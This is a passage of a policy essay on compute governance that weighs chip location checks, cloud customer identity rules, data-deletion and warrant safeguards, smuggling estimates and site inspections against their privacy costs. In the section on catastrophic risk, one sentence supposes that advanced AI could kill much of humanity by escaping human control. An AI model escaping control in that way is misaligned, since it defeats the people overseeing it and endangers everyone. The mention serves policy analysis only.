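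Indexing a threshold addresses only erosion, where a fixed threshold reaches smaller users as chips improve. Congress or BIS could tie the threshold to cost, as SB 1047 partly did, or to the size of the largest clusters. The remote access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is tied to neither. If BIS had set it as a yearly rental bill of about $13 million, it would keep excluding university groups as chips improved. Regular review is a weaker alternative. Under SB 53, California's technology department will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them, and they could make the definitions broader or narrower.

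Purpose limitation is meant to prevent data from being reused for other purposes. For the chip record, one sentence would be enough: Commerce may use it only to detect and prosecute illegal diversion, and may not share it for any other purpose. American law already protects census answers in roughly this way. Congress suspended that protection in 1942, and the Census Bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans, so a purpose limit may fail in the kind of emergency people fear. It is still worth having in ordinary times, when most reuse happens because it is convenient.

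Deletion dates are harder to get around, since nobody can reuse a record that no longer exists. A chip that reports daily for five years produces a log of about 1,800 entries, but deleting each entry after 90 days would keep the log to 90 at most. Investigators will object that smuggling cases take years to build, and BIS already makes exporters keep their records for five years. A reasonable compromise would keep records of unexplained failures for five years and delete records of successful checks within 90 days. Enforcement would lose little, because a successful check only shows that the chip was not somewhere forbidden.

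Warrants protect customers' workloads and private homes better than anything else here. Officials must show evidence against a particular person to get one, so they can't search everyone's data in the hope of finding something. But an agency does not normally need a warrant to read its own files. Once the Commerce Department has recorded chip locations and end users, warrants no longer protect that information unless Congress specifically requires a court order to search it.

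Warrants and subpoenas therefore restrain the government only if companies hold the data. The company then sees each official request and may refuse it. The June amendment does not preserve this arrangement, because it lets Commerce order companies to hand over whatever the department needs to maintain its record. Leaving the data with companies also does not stop them from examining it themselves, so a law that left usage data with Nvidia would need to limit what Nvidia could do with it.

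An expiry clause is the only safeguard on the list that could, in principle, stop every kind of creep, because the whole scheme ends unless Congress renews it. In practice it guarantees little more than a debate over renewal. The agencies used the 2024 renewal of Section 702 to widen it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an expiry date and lapsed for most of the years from 1994 to 2018, but presidents continued the export controls under emergency powers. To be of much use, an expiry clause for the chip record would also have to order Commerce to delete the record and forbid it to rebuild one under another law.

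An independent audit would not by itself prevent misuse, but without one nobody would know whether Commerce was respecting the other limits. Audits are especially important here because the record would be secret and ordinary court review would be unavailable. Auditors should count how many times officials searched the record, for which agency and with what result, and publish the totals. Congress's auditors could already ask for these figures, but the amendment would be stronger if it required Commerce to produce them every year for as long as the record existed.

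Careful drafting helps keep the rules narrow, though it is difficult to prevent their definitions from being widened later. For instance, the text could state that an end user does not include a cloud customer, and it could remove the power to add countries without criteria. These limits would be much firmer if companies could enforce them in court, but Congress would first have to give up at least part of the exemption in section 1762.

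Preventing a change from reporting to permission requires the third kind of clause, which says that Commerce may not require anyone's approval for a chip to keep running. People who support the Chip Security Act only as a way to catch smugglers would lose nothing by accepting this clause. Representative Foster, who wants operating licences, presumably would not accept it. A later Congress could repeal the ban by an ordinary vote, but it would have to do so openly, and Commerce could not impose an approval requirement by reinterpreting the word "direct".

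## Whether the benefits justify the intrusion

Even a tightly drafted rule makes somebody hand over information, so it needs a good reason. European courts test such reasons by asking whether the measure serves its aim, whether something less intrusive could do the job about as well, and, if not, whether the gain is worth what people lose. These three questions work equally well for judging policy.

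### Three aims that need different information

Supporters of these checks want to enforce export controls, stop cybercrime and help governments learn early about dangerous AI development. A check that is reasonable for one of these aims may be useless or excessive for another.

| Aim | Information it needs | Information it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing export controls | The country a chip is in, who ultimately owns a large customer, and how much compute that customer uses | Small customers' names, login records, workloads |
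| Stopping cybercrime | The identity and login records behind a suspicious account, however small, and sometimes its files | Chip locations, the size of training runs |
| Early knowledge of dangerous AI development | Who is training the largest models, how much compute they use, and what the models can do | Small customers' names, unless small models are dangerous too |

Cybercrime is the hardest case for privacy, because hackers rent the same cheap servers as everyone else.

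Cloud records could help a government learn early which developers to ask about dangerous AI, but they wouldn't show whether a model is dangerous. The records can reveal a large training run, but Heim and colleagues say that without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't currently check what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

### How many chips reach China illegally

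The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved compute equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's AI compute.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the export method, they added up cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling. Nearly nine-tenths of the reported total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed. For the dealer method, they multiplied the estimated number of dealers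 in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The export method gave a median of about 530,000 and the dealer method about 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but the estimate of how much smuggling comes to light is not much better than a guess. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Total smuggling would be ten times what investigators have seen if the true share were 10%, but only a quarter larger if it were 80%.

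An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is lower but compatible. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports that smugglers may have moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it calls this data patchy and likely unreliable. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

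Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap this large is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Smuggling is therefore large enough to justify some check. The exact amount is still unknown, even after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that Huang could not or would not tell senators how many chips went to Megaspeed. Epoch's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a location check would not detect those rentals.

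### Whether location checks would catch smugglers

CSET's September 2026 report gives location verification qualified support. It concludes that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. It also argues that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Tavenner interviewed co-author Jacob Feldgoise about the work in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria. Video tours, mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning fell short on security. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. Feldgoise said the checks could deter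 some smuggling but called the exact amount "unknowable".

At best, the method locates a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites CSET at second hand. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

The equipment is cheap compared with the trade it is meant to disrupt. CSIS puts the software update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5–12.5 million a year. Several cases in Epoch's list value an H100 at about $25,000, so the first year would cost at most

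($1 million + $12.5 million) ÷ $25,000 = 540 chips

This leaves out compliance staff and the investigators who follow up the leads, which may be why CSET calls the cost non-trivial.

The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that CSET did not fully weigh the security risks. The timing system would use the same sealed part of the chip that protects customers' data, and R Street fears that a new communication path would defeat that protection altogether. That fear is probably overstated, because the sealed area already has to produce signed messages to prove its identity to customers. But a badly written update could expose customers' data, and any comparison should count that risk against the system.

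### What the gain is worth

The benefit of catching smugglers depends on how much it would slow China down. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including the 660,000 that smugglers supplied. Suppose location checks had halved the smuggling:

1.9 million ÷ (1.9 million − 0.33 million) ≈ 1.2

China would then have had about a sixth less compute. If its stock doubles every year, it would take about three months to grow by the factor of 1.2 needed to make up the difference, and the checks would have delayed China by that long. The low end of Epoch's range of smuggling estimates gives a delay of about two months, and the high end about six. Such a delay could matter a lot in a close race, but it is optimistic to assume that the checks would halve smuggling.

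American policy has also reduced the benefit of monitoring. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that legal sales of Nvidia's H200 help Chinese companies make up for their compute shortage in the short term. It is harder to justify monitoring a Malaysian data centre to keep H100s out of China when the US government lets China buy a better chip. The argument for monitoring still works for newer chips, and Epoch estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

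Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, predicting that people will get around any single point of control. Neither argument makes a coarse location check unreasonable, because it intrudes so little on anyone's privacy. But both count against more intrusive measures, whose defenders would have to show that a few months' delay is worth a permanent loss of privacy.

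There is also a liberty argument for location checks. The Foundation for American Innovation says that confidence in where chips end up would let American companies sell them more freely. If buyers in Malaysia could prove that their chips had stayed put, BIS might be able to relax its new licence requirement there. The Chip Security Act doesn't guarantee this, though, so a Malaysian buyer could face both the licence requirement and the location check.

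### What simpler checks might have caught

The Megaspeed case suggests that officials and sellers have not yet made full use of simpler methods. According to McGuire, citing New York Times reporting, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly incorporated Singapore entity took it over. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips. Because it was a Singapore company on paper, sellers shipped to it without a licence.

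A seller could have asked, without collecting data on anyone else, how such a company planned to use that many chips. According to reporting cited by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia later inventoried the company's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves some 50,000 chips unaccounted for, although nobody has proved that they went to China.

In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. McGuire points out that US export controls don't prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Congress could close that gap without monitoring users.

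Simpler checks don't replace location checks, because a dishonest buyer can prepare plausible answers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, also describes several other routes to China, including purchases by universities. But the Megaspeed case weakens any claim that enforcement failed because officials had too little data about ordinary customers.

### Whether customer checks stop hackers

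The US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, argued in its comment on the proposed cloud rule that the benefits don't justify the intrusion (Voci, 2024). It pointed out that an identity check relies on malicious customers to tell the truth about who and where they are. The Chamber expected state-backed hackers to steal legitimate customers' credentials and so appear to be Americans, whom the proposal largely exempted. Other hackers use prepaid cards, internet phone numbers and VPNs, and abandon their servers quickly. The Chamber also cited the doubts of the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee.

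Some of the Chamber's evidence is weaker than it looks. It cites a security company's finding that intruders took an average of 62 minutes in 2023 to move from the first machine they compromised to others on the victim's network. That shows how fast attacks are, but not whether checking customers before they rent a server would stop any. The Chamber's members include the cloud companies that would have paid for the checks. The Chamber also said it knew of no academic, government or industry analysis comparing identification requirements across the sector, which weakens the case for the checks as much as the case against them.

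Customer checks could be justified even if they don't stop the best hackers. They can make it harder for ordinary criminals to operate, make careless resellers ask who is behind an order, and leave names and payment records for investigators to follow. These effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them for cloud hosting.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and the measured results are mixed. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized around 0.2% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That share is very low, but it doesn't account for criminals whom the checks deterred.

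The best experiment tested firms that set up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed about 3,700 of these firms in more than 180 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company that would keep their identity private. International standards required the firms to identify their clients, but 48% of the replies did not include a request for proper identification, and 22% did not request any identification at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. So identity checks can work, but they achieve much less without enforcement.

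Bank records are more useful once an investigation has begun. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service have said that in more than 80% of the cases they recommend for prosecution, the main suspect appears in a report filed by a bank or similar business. This supports the claim that customer checks produce useful records, though it doesn't show that the reports started the cases.

Small institutions pay relatively more for compliance. A 2020 Government Accountability Office study of 11 American banks found that anti-money-laundering rules cost the three smallest about 2% of their operating expenses and the three largest less than 1%. Small cloud providers would probably face a similar disadvantage. Their spending might also achieve less than the banks' does. Banks in most countries follow common standards, but the Chamber says that foreign cloud providers generally don't verify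 identities, and a hacker turned away by an American provider can rent a server abroad in minutes.

A general duty to identify cloud customers therefore does badly on the first step of the test when the aim is to stop hackers, and less intrusive alternatives count against it on the second. An ownership check on customers who rent hundreds of chips does much better, because nobody can enforce BIS's remote access rule without knowing who owns the largest customers. Even this check could be less intrusive if providers started with public company registers and questioned only customers whose ownership remained unclear.

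### Inspecting the largest sites

Governments could inspect large data centres instead of collecting signals from every chip. The number of sites is manageable. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) contains 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and the largest at the time, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew 300 megawatts. Suppose teams of three inspectors spent a week at each of 300 sites four times a year:

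300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 person-weeks

At 45 working weeks a year, that would take 80 inspectors. They wouldn't have to check every chip either. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing and the inspectors asked to see 60 chosen at random from the register, the chance of finding at least one gap would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The visits would have to be unannounced. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers. Inspectors could detect this by checking each chip's signed identity, at least on models that support it. They would also need the host country's permission and would miss chips that never reached a registered site.

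Inspection's main privacy advantage is that it leaves no continuous log, but CSET's simulations suggest that it costs more per diverted chip found. For commercial data centres, the best compromise is probably CSET's recommendation to use signal timing and investigate leads with inspections, provided the logs are kept only briefly.

### Reports from developers

The least intrusive way to learn about dangerous AI early is to ask the companies that build it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, or after they learn that it will. Neither the Act nor California's SB 53 requires records on everyone who rents a server.

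Heim and colleagues doubt that governments can rely on this, because companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts. But customer checks would not solve the whole problem. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies, some of which build AI themselves. They want the rules to cover internal use as well, because a company that trains a model in its own data centre has no outside provider to identify it, though governments already know who these companies are.

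Customer checks above a high threshold would mainly help find secretive developers who rent their chips. Officials could check known companies' reports against chip purchases and electricity use. Rewards for whistleblowers could help too. The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people 10–30% of the fines collected after their tips about export violations, and a similar scheme could reward employees who report a hidden training run.

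### Orders based on suspicion

Another option is to monitor only the people and shipments that officials have reason to suspect. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in certain chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. A hidden tracker is more intrusive for its target than a timing check, because it can follow a crate to a particular warehouse. But officials must first decide that a shipment is risky, and everyone else goes unmonitored.

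Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can already order a cloud provider to preserve its existing records on an account for 90 days, which can be extended, while they obtain a subpoena or court order. This avoids keeping every customer's file for years. But the order doesn't help if the provider never collected the customer's name or deleted the records before anyone became suspicious.

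The Chamber preferred programmes in which providers look for abuse and act on it. These may catch more hackers than identity checks, because someone who attacks a hospital under a false name still has to behave like an attacker. But they are not automatically better for privacy. An alarm triggered by a flood of malicious traffic reveals little about customers, while a system that examines everyone's files would reveal more than an identity check. A less intrusive programme would look only at traffic patterns and ask for identification after an alarm.

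### When the feared harm is a catastrophe

Some supporters of compute monitoring think advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity, for example by helping someone design a pandemic pathogen or by escaping human control. They accept more intrusion than people who think this is very unlikely. One can estimate a measure's benefit by multiplying the chance of the catastrophe by the share of that chance the measure removes and by the number of people who would die.

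Suppose a check removes 1% of the risk and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. One person puts its chance at 10%, another at 0.1%:

10% × 1% × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths avoided

0.1% × 1% × 8 billion = 80,000 expected deaths avoided

The two people's figures differ by a factor of a hundred, yet even the sceptic's would seem to outweigh almost any loss of privacy. Objectors consider this reasoning flawed because, with stakes this large, it would also justify inspecting every laptop, as long as someone claimed that doing so removed a tiny fraction of the risk.

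Supporters can reply that each measure should be compared with the next mildest one, so a law on top of developers' reports should be judged by the extra risk it removes. This only partly answers the objection, because if keeping identity files on every cloud customer removed just another 0.01% of the risk, the first person's calculation would still give 80,000 expected deaths avoided.

The calculation also leaves out harm the monitoring itself might cause. A government that could see and stop all large computations might use that power to make itself impossible to remove, which would also be a catastrophe. Once both dangers are included, the answer depends on very small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. A claimed reduction in risk should therefore carry little weight until someone can explain how the check would produce it and show that the check works, at least in trials.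 Some objectors would go further and rule out certain intrusions, such as reading private workloads without a warrant, whatever the calculation shows. Supporters who think the danger is real and near will find such limits reckless, and this part of the disagreement is probably more about values than facts.

### What evidence would change minds

Much of the rest depends on facts that people could find out. For location checks, the most useful evidence would be a published trial in which owners of real chips try to fake their locations. If they succeeded cheaply, supporters would have to concede that the checks mostly burden honest owners. If they usually failed, and the checks also exposed smuggling that ordinary investigators had missed, critics who call the checks useless should change their minds.

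Researchers could test customer checks by comparing attacks from hosts that verify identities with attacks from similar hosts that don't. They would need to count attacks that moved to another host, because those attacks haven't been prevented. The case for identifying small customers would be stronger if total attacks fell sharply, and very weak if they didn't fall at all.

The discovery of a large secret training run on rented chips would be strong evidence that checking big customers is needed to guard against dangerous AI. If every large run on rented chips over several years turned out to belong to a company that was already reporting, that would suggest developers' reports are enough. Proof that small models can cause mass deaths would have a less predictable effect, because it would make the danger more serious but would also require supporters to defend monitoring much smaller users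 or look for protection elsewhere, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.
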